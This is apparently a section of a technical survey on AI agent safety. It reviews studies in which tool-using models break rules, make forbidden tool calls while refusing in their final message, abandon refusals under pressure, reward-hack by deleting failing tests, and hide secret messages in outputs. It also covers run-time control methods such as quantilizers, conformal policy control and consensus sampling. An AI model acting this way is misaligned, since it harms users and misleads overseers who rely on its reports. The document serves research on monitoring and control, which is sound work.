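Much of the evidence that a model behaves safely comes from chat, where the usual test is whether it refuses harmful requests. When a model has tools, its context also includes tool descriptions and results, and its answer can be a command that software executes. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether safe behavior in chat carries over to this setting. None of the results below is a measurement of KL divergence, and the developers of most of the models have not said whether they used a KL penalty, but the studies do show how far a measurement made on chat prompts can be trusted for agents.

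*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) compared two models with and without tools, keeping the prompts and rules the same. In 1,500 simulated financial scenarios, both models followed the rules perfectly when they could only write text. With tools, they broke the rules in up to 85% of cases and found ways around the constraints without any adversarial prompting. The effect is large, but the study covers only two models and one kind of task.

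*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) tested five open models on 384 harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each model received matched versions of every request, one in chat and one with tools such as a wire-transfer function. Fixed rules determined whether its tool calls were unsafe, for example because they omitted a required authorization. Of the requests a model refused in chat, between 10% (Command R 7B) and 52% (Qwen3-14B) led to an unsafe tool call when the model had tools.

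The tool versions also named specific tools, so tool access was not the only difference. Command R, which had the lowest figure, called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, reduced the share from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

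Gupta and colleagues also measured a pattern of activity inside the models that is associated with refusing. In four of the five models, the pattern was weaker when tools were available, and in all five a weaker pattern predicted unsafe tool calls. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly by stopping the model from calling a tool at all. The change in context therefore seems to weaken the learned refusal, though this explains only part of the failure.

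A model can attempt a forbidden tool call and then decline the request in its final message. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found this in all six frontier models it tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. It counted 219 such cases even when the system prompt instructed the model to check that each action was authorized. An evaluator who reads only the final message can record these runs as refusals. Most of the scenarios used jailbreak techniques, and in several domains any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so the results are weak evidence of how often this would happen with ordinary users.

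In longer interactions, a refusal may not last. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, measures how often a model that first refuses a dangerous request later carries it out under continued pressure. The rate was 10% or less for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models, but 47% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 60% for Mistral Large 3. Stable refusals are therefore achievable, but a model's first refusal is poor evidence that it will keep refusing.

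Training for agent tasks can erode safety. According to *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025), reinforcement learning that taught chat models to use a search tool made them more likely to run a series of harmful searches. Adding a penalty for search queries whose internal representation moved in a harmful direction restored the original level of safety within 200 training steps, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. This penalty applied directly to the behavior that had worsened, unlike a general KL penalty.

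The most encouraging results come from Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*. He used 144 simulated tasks, most of them legitimate requests with a hidden risk, such as freeing space on a full disk without deleting important files. All 19 open-weight models he tested scored poorly on safety, typically acting at the first opportunity instead of gathering information. He suggests that their developers' safety training may not have carried over to complex agent tasks.

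Plaut then trained four models on examples of safe agent behavior and afterwards on examples of helpful behavior. About 84% of the safety gain survived the second stage. His method, direct preference optimization, trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs while keeping it close to a reference model. In the second stage, the reference was the safety-trained model and the training data consisted of agent tasks, so the regularization favored safe behavior in the same kind of setting he tested. He tried only two similar regularization strengths, so the contribution of regularization to the result is unknown. Across all his training configurations, safer models were also less helpful.

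Developers have seen the same problem in very long runs. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for long periods revealed unwanted behavior that pre-deployment evaluations had missed. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them specifically for this helped. It recommends that evaluations match deployment in the kind and length of runs.

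## Selection, tools and executed code around the model

A deployed agent is a model plus a *scaffold*, the software that calls the model, selects among its outputs, runs its tools and feeds the results back. A coding agent's scaffold might request sixteen versions of a bug fix, run the project's tests on each, install the version with the best result and show the model any error messages. The KL penalty in training compared only two models' token probabilities, so an assessor has to check whether it measured each part of the scaffold.

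| Part of the system | What a training penalty can measure | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool list | Divergence under the training instructions and tools | Divergence under any others |
| Selector | The probability of each sample | The probability that the selector returns it |
| Executed code | The probability that the model writes the code | What the code does and how often it runs |
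| Other models that the agent calls | The probability of the request | Everything those models write |

The first row follows from the training objective. In Chen and colleagues' general objective for agents, the policy and the reference model receive the same training prompt and the same tools, which in their work are a search tool and a Python interpreter. If an operator later adds an email tool, both models' probabilities can change, and no divergence computed during training covers the new setting.

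### Selection among several samples

In *best-of-n* sampling, the scaffold draws n independent answers from the model, a reward model or some other scorer ranks them, and the user gets the top one. The weights stay fixed, but the system's answers no longer follow the model's probabilities. An answer that the scorer ranks above all others reaches the user unless it is missing from all n samples. If the model gives that answer a probability of q per sample, the system returns it with probability

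1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Researchers usually give the KL divergence of best-of-n from the model that supplies the samples as

log n − (n − 1)/n

Suppose the top-ranked output is a bug fix that passes the test suite by deleting the failing test. The table shows how often the system would return it.

| n | Divergence by the formula | Returned, if q = 0.1% | Returned, if q = 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 nats | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
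| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.6% | 0.0016% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 9.5% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 63% | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 nats | nearly 100% | 5.8% |

The formula is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers treat it as exact. If a model can give just two answers, each with probability 0.5, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with n. The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so unlikely that the same one rarely appears twice among the n samples. That is normal for long texts, but an agent choosing one of five tools may be much closer to the two-answer case.

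Best-of-n also caps the likelihood ratio, so no answer can become more than n times as likely as before. A KL penalty has no such cap. The bounds on Rényi divergence in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lead to the same limit, since they approach log n as the order increases. At n = 16, the probability of a one-in-a-million output can therefore rise to at most 0.0016%. The event bound, which uses only the KL divergence of 1.84 nats, would allow about 17%.

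This cap is relative to the trained policy, however, so selection can amplify changes that training has already made. Suppose training raised the probability of the test-deleting fix from one in a million to one in a thousand. That can add as little as 0.006 nats to the divergence, too little to notice in a log. A scaffold that picks the best of 1,000 samples would then return the fix 63% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the same scaffold around the reference model.

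Selection can also make a system safer. If 10% of a model's answers are unsafe and the scorer always ranks safe answers higher, the best of 16 samples is unsafe only when all 16 are, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. The outcome depends on what the scorer rewards. A scorer that on rare occasions rates a bad answer too highly is a poor safeguard when many samples are drawn, because a larger sample is more likely to include such an answer.

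Gao and colleagues measured this effect alongside their reinforcement learning experiments. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score under best-of-n followed the curve

d · (a − b · d)

They fitted this form to data for n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with a run at n = 60,000. The curve falls back to its starting level at four times the divergence at which it peaks. If quality peaked at 2 nats (n ≈ 19), all of the gain would be gone at 8 nats (n ≈ 8,100).

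Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve the gold score and to damage it. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across the two methods. A developer who found 10 nats acceptable in training cannot assume that 10 nats of best-of-n selection would be acceptable.

Later work calls the decline inference-time reward hacking. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as true reward falling once selection passes some strength, while the proxy reward and the divergence keep rising. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports the same rise and fall for ordinary best-of-n. According to *Whether or Where?* (2026), the usual tests of reward models reveal little of the problem, because they average accuracy over typical answers, while selection depends on the few highest-scoring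 ones.

The effect also appears in models that control robots from camera images and instructions. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that as n grew, selection increasingly favored actions whose scores were too high. The paper also tested a softer rule that picks randomly among 75 candidates but favors higher scores. No single strength of preference worked best for both safety and task performance under every kind of scoring error, and the paper describes the benefit as modest.

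A scaffold can repeat the selection at every step. By the chain rule, picking the best of 16 actions at each of 50 steps can raise the divergence from the unselected policy to 50 × 1.84, or 92 nats. Beirami and colleagues cite work that uses best-of-n to jailbreak models. A user can do the same without selection software by resending a forbidden request until one answer complies.

### Programs that the agent writes

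When an agent writes a program, the KL penalty applies to the program's tokens, or to some of them if the developers mask out code. An interpreter then runs the program. What the program does can add to the divergence only through output that returns to the model and affects what it writes next.

Suppose a reference model, asked to tidy a customer database, would write a certain script once in 10,000 attempts. The script deletes accounts that look inactive and schedules itself to run every hour. Training the policy to write this script every time adds log 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, to the divergence on that task. This amount is added only once, when the policy writes the script, but the script then runs 8,760 times a year without the policy producing another token. If the script sends each customer's record to a second language model and acts on the reply, the second model's text doesn't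 count towards the divergence either.

Deleting accounts with individual commands could produce a far larger KL divergence than deleting them with a script. If the reference model would choose each deletion only once in 10,000 times, whatever had come before, making 1,000 deletions certain would take about 9,200 nats. A script that deletes the same accounts in a loop can take only 9.2 nats, if the reference model would write it once in 10,000 times. A real reference model would probably come to expect further deletions after the first few, so the true figure for individual commands would be lower.

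Even 9.2 nats may be a weak deterrent. At β = 0.001, it subtracts 0.0092 from the reward. On a task where success gives a reward of 1, a script that raised the success rate by one percentage point would more than offset that. The penalty would be much smaller for a policy that wrote the script only occasionally, since substituting it in 1% of attempts adds about 0.037 nats by a formula from Kwa and colleagues.

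Changes of very different importance can also add the same divergence. If the policy always gives a variable a name that the reference model would choose once in 10,000 times, that also adds 9.2 nats, although the program does exactly what it did before. Conversely, if an operator runs a script with permission to modify the live database instead of a test copy, the script becomes much more dangerous but the divergence doesn't change.

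### Whether a small divergence would bound the effects

There is a serious argument that a KL penalty also limits the effects of code. These effects come from the agent's tokens and the environment's response to them. If the environment responds to the same tokens in the same way whether the policy or the reference model wrote them, every later effect comes from passing their rollouts through the same process. By the data-processing inequality, the event bound then applies to a deleted account, a message written by another model, or the contents of the database a year later.

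If the trajectory divergence in the real environment were 0.1 nats, a script that the reference model writes once in 10,000 attempts could appear in at most 2.3% of the policy's attempts. Damage that only this script can cause could also occur in at most 2.3% of attempts, no matter how often the script ran or how many other models it called. More generally, a small trajectory divergence limits how much more likely any effect can be with the policy than with the reference model in the same scaffold.

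The argument also covers selection, provided the divergence includes every sample the scaffold draws. With n independent samples, the total is n times the divergence of one. If the divergence averages 0.1 nats per answer and the scaffold picks the best of 16, the total is 1.6 nats, even though only one answer reaches the user.

The objection's mathematics is correct, but training doesn't establish its premise. The divergence in a training log is measured on the training prompts, tools and run lengths, and usually on single samples before any selection. A developer could run the complete scaffold in its real environment and measure the trajectory divergence there, but a KL penalty in training is no evidence that anyone has done this or that the result would be small. The divergence may well be large for long runs, and the 200 nats in the earlier example of a 100,000-token run would be enough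 to make even the one-in-10,000 script certain.

The bound also offers little protection when the reference model itself might write the harmful program. If the reference model writes a script with a dangerous flaw in 5% of attempts, a policy with a divergence of 0.1 nats could do so in up to 17%. An assessor needs to know this rate for the reference model in the scaffold being assessed, and a developer who has tested that model only in chat won't have it.

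Cohen and colleagues note that a finite KL divergence rules out anything that is impossible under the reference model. This rarely helps with programs, because a language model could in principle write any program that fits within its output limit. An effect has zero probability only if the environment prevents it, for example because the agent's database account has no permission to delete anything. That protection would be just as strong without a KL penalty in training.

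### Penalizing changes in the states an agent reaches

Developers can also apply a penalty to the situations an agent brings about. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a penalty on the policy's *occupancy measure*, which records how much of its time an agent spends in each state, or in each state-action pair, with later steps counting for less. They compared this with the usual penalty on action probabilities.

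One of their examples is a simulated insulin controller for diabetes patients. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy trained on this reward gives slightly less insulin at each step than the base policy (their term for the reference model), so its action probabilities stay close to the base policy's. But the small reductions add up, and the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range and far from where the base policy would have left it.

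Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalizing the average divergence between action probabilities can't guarantee an improvement in true reward over the base policy. The result holds for KL divergence and a wide family of related measures, and for any penalty that increases with the average. The proof uses a policy that doubles a small probability of entering a bad state it can't leave.

Similarly, suppose an agent under the base policy has a 0.1% chance at each step of permanently disabling a system's audit log, and training raises this to 0.2%. Until that happens, the divergence is about 0.0004 nats per step. After 1,000 steps, the base policy has disabled the log in 63% of runs and the new policy in 86%. If both chances were ten times smaller and the run ten times longer, the divergence per step would fall about tenfold, but the two percentages would barely change and the trajectory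 divergence would still be about 0.17 nats. The theorem's warning therefore applies to per-step averages, because the divergence summed over the whole rollout does reflect the change.

Laidlaw and colleagues' own guarantee concerns a proxy whose correlation with the true reward is r in the states and actions that the base policy visits. The true reward, in standard deviations, rises by at least

(1/r) · ( gain in proxy reward − √( (1 − r²) · χ² ) )

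where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures and the gain is also in standard deviations. With r = 0.8, a gain of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.5. With χ² = 4, the expression is negative and guarantees no improvement. The result applies only if the policy never reaches a combination of state and action that the base policy never reaches.

Chi-squared divergence averages the probability ratio minus 1, whereas KL divergence averages the log of the ratio. A combination that the policy visits 1,000 times as often as the reference policy does therefore contributes about 1,000 to the chi-squared average and about 6.9 to the KL average. Laidlaw and colleagues prefer chi-squared for this reason. Kwa and colleagues agree that moving a KL penalty from actions to states would not remove its weakness against rare, extreme rewards.

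Occupancy measures are impossible to calculate exactly in a large environment, so the training method, ORPO, uses a second network, the discriminator, which learns to distinguish the policy's states and actions from the base policy's. Its output is used to estimate the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures, and ORPO reduces the reward where that ratio is high.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the method in five environments, with five random seeds for each setting. The table shows the median true reward at the best penalty strength, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands.

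| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato-watering robot | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
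| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not run |

Without a penalty, every policy did much worse than its base policy. In the traffic simulation, self-driving cars blocked the on-ramps to keep the average highway speed high. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the KL penalty on actions prevented this collapse, but for glucose and the pandemic it left the policy no better than the base policy. In the glucose task, a KL penalty on states and actions scored −48.9, so most of the improvement came from penalizing states rather than switching to chi-squared. For the tomato robot, the same KL penalty reached only 6.86, so switching to chi-squared mattered more in that task.

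The comparison makes all the penalties look somewhat better than they would in practice, because the researchers chose each one's strength based on the true reward it produced, which a developer normally can't observe. The chat model provides little evidence about states, because the two kinds of penalty are equivalent for single replies. The model's last two scores therefore differ only in the choice between KL and chi-squared.

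Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for KL divergence when each token counts as an action and the state is the text so far, since only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. They expected the two kinds of penalty to diverge once developers trained language models to use tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the agent's whole transcript, including tool results, the environment's probabilities cancel as they do in the chain rule, and the two KL divergences remain equal. To penalize what a script did to a database, the state given to the discriminator would have to include the database's contents, with any changes made after the agent's last token. None of the five experiments involved a language model with tools.

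Like the KL penalty, ORPO acts only during training. Comparing the states that the deployed agent reaches with those the base policy reaches requires a separate monitor.

Even during training, the penalty depends on how well the discriminator is trained. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that ORPO's discriminator received too few updates and that ORPO's policies still reached some combinations of state and action that the reference policy never did. Training the discriminator more thoroughly made these visits much less common. Their method trains a policy against the worst reward function that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It beat ORPO on worst-case reward, which it was designed to improve.

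In the pandemic and glucose environments, Liu and colleagues' discriminator flagged no such unvisited combinations. They note that the policies may not explain this result, because the discriminator could have been undertrained or unable to detect rare events outside the reference policy's experience. They leave reliable detection of those events as an open problem.

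## Enforcing a limit while the model runs

To limit a deployed model, software has to check each output before it takes effect. The check needs four things, and a KL penalty in training supplies none of them.

1. *A trusted reference model at run time.* The operator keeps the reference model loaded and has evidence of how often it causes harm in the setting where the agent works.
2. *Output probabilities from both models.* The software compares the probabilities that the two models give to the same output, under the sampling rule in use. An operator who receives only text from a model can't make this comparison.
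3. *A rule that rejects or resamples.* Some outputs must never reach the user or the tools.
4. *A fallback.* If no output passes, the system can use the reference model's output, ask a person or do nothing.

The methods below limit likelihood ratios, which restrains rare events much more than a KL limit does.

### Quantilizers

In a 2016 workshop paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the *quantilizer* as a safer alternative to an agent that maximizes expected reward. Her abstract, reprinted in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a maximizer that must make money on the stock market, without regard for whether it causes a crash.

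A quantilizer ranks the reference model's possible actions by expected reward and keeps the top actions that together make up a fraction q of the reference model's probability. It then samples from these actions in proportion to their reference probabilities. Each kept action becomes 1/q times as likely as under the reference model, and all other actions get a probability of zero. Expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what it would be under the reference model, even if the reward leaves out that kind of harm.

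With q = 1%, the factor is 100. If the reference model crashes the market once in a million actions, the quantilizer crashes it at most once in 10,000. It reaches that rate only if every action that causes a crash ranks in the top 1%, which could happen if crashes are profitable. If the reference model causes some kind of damage in 1% of its actions, the bound is 100% and offers no protection.

The method therefore relies on the reference model rarely making the mistakes that the reward overlooks. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends this assumption for a reference based on a human teacher, who may forget to penalize some mistakes but should remember the ones they often make. The post adds that when the overlooked harm could be anything, quantilizers give the best guaranteed lower bound on performance.

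An operator could approximate a quantilizer by drawing 10,000 actions from the reference model, ranking them and choosing at random among the best 100. Best-of-100 sampling from the reference model has the same cap of 100. Both methods sample from the reference model rather than the trained policy, so unlike the scaffolds in the last section, they cannot amplify changes that training has made. *Explained Simply Quantilizers*, an introductory post, describes q as an adjustable trade-off between effectiveness and risk and calls the idea theoretical for now.

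The basic definition covers a single decision. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends it to problems with many steps and gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The algorithm applies to problems with a finite set of states, but a language agent has far too many possible contexts to list.

### Conformal Policy Control

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for calculating how far a trained policy of unknown risk may depart from an older policy that is known to be safe enough. The method is conformal, which means it uses recorded data to set a threshold with a statistically guaranteed error rate.

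1. The safe policy runs, and the developers record each context, each action and whether the action violated a constraint. These records are the calibration data.
2. The operator states a risk tolerance, such as violations in at most 10% of cases.
3. For a candidate cap c, the software defines a capped policy:

   capped(a | x) = min( π(a | x), c · ref(a | x) ) / ψ

Here ref is the safe policy and ψ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Prinster and colleagues write the cap as β, but it is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty.
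4. The software estimates the capped policy's risk without running it. It weights each recorded case by the capped policy's probability for that action divided by the safe policy's, so actions that would become more common count for more. It also adds an imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible outcome, to allow for what the sample may have missed.
5. The software starts with a small cap and raises it until the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance, then keeps the last cap that passed.
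6. In deployment, the software draws proposed actions and rejects some, so that the accepted actions follow the capped policy.

Suppose a maintenance agent can make a routine fix, change a configuration or restart a database. The safe policy chooses these with probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and the trained policy with probabilities 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. Every restart violates a constraint. In 1,000 recorded cases, the safe policy restarted the database ten times.

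| Cap | Routine fix | Configuration change | Restart | Estimated risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 30.0% | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 45.0% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 5 | 36.4% | 54.5% | 9.1% | 9.9% |
| 10 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 16.7% | 18.0% |
| None | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 52.4% |

At a cap of 5, each recorded restart has a weight of 9.1, so the ten restarts make up 91 of a total weight of 1,000. The imaginary case adds 9.1 to both numbers, which raises the restarts' share to 100 out of 1,009, or 9.9%. With a tolerance of 10%, the software would choose this cap from the table.

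The trained policy can then propose the actions. The software accepts every routine fix and configuration change but only one restart in ten, so it needs 1.8 proposals on average for each action it accepts. A restart ends up 9.1 times as likely as under the safe policy, although the cap is 5, because the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one after the rejections. The bound on the likelihood ratio is therefore c/ψ, where c is the cap and ψ is the fraction of proposals accepted.

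Prinster and colleagues search upwards from small caps for a statistical reason. If a developer estimated the risk of many candidate policies and took the boldest one that looked safe, the choice would favor candidates whose risk the data happened to understate. Their rule accepts a cap only if all the smaller caps also pass. They prove that the average loss is then at most

α + max(α, B − α) · ε

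where α is the tolerance, B is the worst possible loss, and ε measures how much the chosen cap would change, in relative terms, if one calibration case were replaced. With α = 10%, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 11.8%. The proof also requires exact weights, which are too expensive to compute when the data come from several rounds of policies. The practical algorithm approximates them, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

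#### The three experiments

In the first experiment, Prinster and colleagues tested a related method that sets a threshold for discarding doubtful claims and doesn't change the policy. They applied it to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers to medical questions. Averaged over 25 random splits of the data, the proportion of kept claims that were false stayed at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many of the true claims as the two older methods it was compared with.

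In the second, an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three datasets covering robot-arm movements, airfoils and health care. The researchers marked some records as off limits. With a tolerance of 20%, policy control kept violations to the target while the prediction error fell, sometimes below that of the uncontrolled algorithm.

Only the third applied policy control to a language model, a small one with 14 million parameters. The model proposed sequences of 32 tokens in a synthetic problem modelled on the design of biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals soon broke the problem's rules. Policy control kept that share near the chosen tolerance, and tolerances above 60% gave slightly better final results than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. A tolerance of 60% may suit a search for molecules, but a safety claim about an agent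 would need a tolerance thousands of times smaller.

#### What the guarantee assumes

The safe policy must already meet the tolerance, and someone must be able to recognize a violation in the records. Both policies must also give some probability to the same actions. Sampling that cuts off unlikely tokens can break this condition, but mixing a little of the safe policy into the trained one restores it.

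Prinster and colleagues describe the guarantee as an average over contexts and over possible sets of calibration data, so it can hold even if the agent always fails on a rare type of prompt. An average divergence can miss such failures in the same way. The guarantee also requires the contexts in deployment to resemble those in the calibration data, so the operator may have to recalibrate if they change.

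Very low tolerances require a lot of data. With 1,000 recorded cases, the imaginary worst case adds at least 1/1,001 to the estimate, so no policy can be approved at a tolerance below about 0.1%. Approving even the safe policy at a tolerance of one in a million would take about a million recorded cases with no violations. If the capped policy could make some action ten times as likely as the safe policy does, approving it would take about ten million.

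### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a method for an operator who has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. It targets harms that nobody can find by inspecting an output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary image or a well-disguised flaw in a long program. An unsafe model that hides such a message gives its output a much higher probability than the safe models do, so comparing the probabilities can expose it.

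The procedure runs for up to R rounds.

1. The software picks one of the k models at random and samples an output from it.
2. It computes the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. It accepts the output with probability

   (average of the s smallest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

4. If it has accepted nothing after R rounds, it abstains, which means that it returns no output.

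Suppose there are three models, two of which are assumed safe. If the three models give an output probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4%, the software accepts it with probability 2.5/3, or 83%. If one model gives an output a probability of 30% and the other two each give it one in a million, the software accepts it about one time in 100,000.

In any one round, the probability of returning a particular output is the average of the s smallest probabilities that the models assign to it. This can't exceed the average over the s safe models, whatever the other models do. Summing over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds shows that the risk is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. This bound holds for any definition of "unsafe", including one nobody has written down.

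If each round has probability Z of accepting something, the software abstains with probability (1 − Z)ᴿ. Suppose R is 100, the safe models have an average risk of one in a million, and Z is 2%. The risk is then at most 1 in 10,000, and the software abstains 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, of the time. The exact output distribution gives a tighter bound of about 1 in 23,000, but using it requires knowing Z for the given prompt.

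#### Tests and weaknesses

Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling with Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates images token by token. For 30 prompts, they combined two ordinary sources with a third that hid a fictitious 20-digit credit card number in each image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 of the third source's images. Picking a source at random would return such an image a third of the time, but consensus sampling never did. Its abstention rate fell from 37% with one round to zero with four.

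They call this a sanity check. With only 30 prompts, the true rate of unsafe images could be as high as 12% at the 95% confidence level. Both ordinary sources also came from the same model, so they agreed perfectly about ordinary images, which two independently trained models would not do.

The method depends on the overlap between the safe models, which is the sum, over all possible outputs, of the lowest probability any safe model gives each output. If two of three models are safe and their overlap is 0.2, the probability of abstaining is at most 0.9ᴿ. However, Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between language models may shrink exponentially with the length of the output.

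In the two-token example from the first section, one model gives A and B probabilities of 0.5 each, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Their overlap is 0.5 + 0.4, or 90%, for one token, but it falls to about 31% for 100 independent tokens and about 0.14% for 1,000. If an operator ran consensus sampling on these two models and assumed that only one was safe, Z would equal the overlap, and a 1,000-token output would take about 700 rounds on average. Allowing that many rounds would raise the guaranteed upper limit on risk to 700 times the safer model's risk. Kalai and colleagues expect more overlap where the possible answers are constrained, as in yes-or-no decisions or chemical formulas.

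The models also have to fail independently enough that s of them are safe on the same prompt. Jailbreak prompts often work on many models at once, and in that case the consensus is unsafe too. Kalai and colleagues think the method may work better against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model, because the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models.

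*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticizes the frequent abstention and points out that colluding models can cause harm by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. Collusion doesn't break the theorem, but it can increase abstention and make a larger share of the accepted outputs unsafe. The paper proposes a variant that never abstains and instead returns one of the rejected candidates if every round fails.

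That adds a second term to the risk bound, equal to the probability that all rounds fail times the probability that the chosen leftover is unsafe. The paper treats this term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. But with 100 rounds and a 2% acceptance rate, it could be as large as 13%, more than a thousand times the original bound of 1 in 10,000. The original bound holds only if the system can return nothing when every round fails.

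### The copyright precedent

Consensus sampling builds on earlier work about copyright. In *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) compare a model with a "safe" one trained without a particular copyrighted work. They call a model *k-near access-free* if, for every prompt and every protected work, its output distribution is within k bits of the safe model's. When this distance is the log of the largest likelihood ratio, the model is at most 2ᵏ times as likely as the safe model to produce something resembling the work.

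One algorithm enforces such a limit during sampling. It draws an output from the original model and accepts it only if the original model's probability for that output is at most 2ᵏ times each safe model's probability. Otherwise it draws again. Since rejection makes the remaining outputs more likely, the final limit is k + log₂(1/acceptance rate) bits. With k = 10 and half of all samples accepted, the limit is 11 bits, or a factor of 2,048. At that rate, each accepted output takes two samples on average, and the algorithm must compute each sample's probability under every model.

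Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, showed that the guarantee for one prompt doesn't extend to many. (He is not the Cohen of the silent-teacher experiment.) For any k above zero, he constructs a model that is k-near access-free but lets a user recover its entire training set word for word with probability above 99%. Each answer reveals at most about k bits, and the user asks enough questions to collect them all. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the training set and with 1/k.

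The model in this proof was designed to leak, and Cohen says that near access-freeness may still protect well in many natural settings. Leakage also accumulates across answers in consensus sampling. Kalai and colleagues prove that each answer can reveal at most log₂(R + 1) bits about a secret held by the unsafe models. At R = 100 this is about 6.7 bits, so the 67-bit card number in their image experiment could in principle leak over about eleven answers.

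### What run-time limits cost an agent

The methods differ in how much work they add and in what happens when no output passes.

| Method | Limit on one output | Extra work | If nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 1% | 100 times the reference model's expected harm | Many reference samples, ranked by reward | Does not arise, since there is always a top 1% |
| Conformal Policy Control | The stated tolerance on average, plus a stability term | Calibration runs, then both models' probabilities for each proposal | Uses the safe policy if no cap passes |
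| Consensus sampling, R = 100 | 100 times the average risk of the safest s models | Up to 100 samples, each scored by k models | Abstains |
| Near access-free sampling | 2ᵏ times the safe model's risk, divided by the acceptance rate | Repeated samples, each scored by every safe model | Keeps sampling |

In the worked example with R = 100 and a 2% acceptance rate, consensus sampling draws about 43 samples per step on average. With three models, it also computes about 130 probabilities. Scoring an existing text is faster than generating it, but an agent that takes thousands of steps would have to repeat this work at each one.

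The software has to apply the limit before an action runs. Rejecting a proposed command leaves the database unchanged, but rejecting a whole rollout after the agent has deleted records doesn't restore them. Checking complete rollouts would require a sandbox or some other way to undo the agent's actions. The software must also apply the limit after the scaffold makes any selection among outputs. If the scaffold collects 16 outputs that have each passed consensus sampling and picks the one with the highest reward, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per output can rise to about 1 in 625.

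The chance that an agent abstains at some point also grows with the length of a run. If it had a 13% chance of abstaining at each step, independently of the others, it would complete 50 steps without abstaining in about 0.1% of runs. Kalai and colleagues count abstention as safe, which is reasonable for a chat answer. But an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer database may leave it unusable, so the operator needs a fallback that is safe at every stage of the task.

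Running the sampler again whenever it abstains weakens the limit. Two attempts of 100 rounds are equivalent to one attempt of 200, which doubles the guaranteed maximum risk. A scaffold that retries until it gets an answer removes the limit on rounds. Asking a person for help instead, as the pessimistic imitator does, would avoid this problem.

#### How per-step guarantees add up

The probability that at least one step goes wrong is at most the sum of the probabilities for the individual steps. This is the *union bound*, and it holds even if the steps influence one another, provided that each step's limit applies no matter what happened in earlier steps.

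| Steps | Bound for the run at 1 in 10,000 per step | Bound for the run at 1 in a million per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1% |

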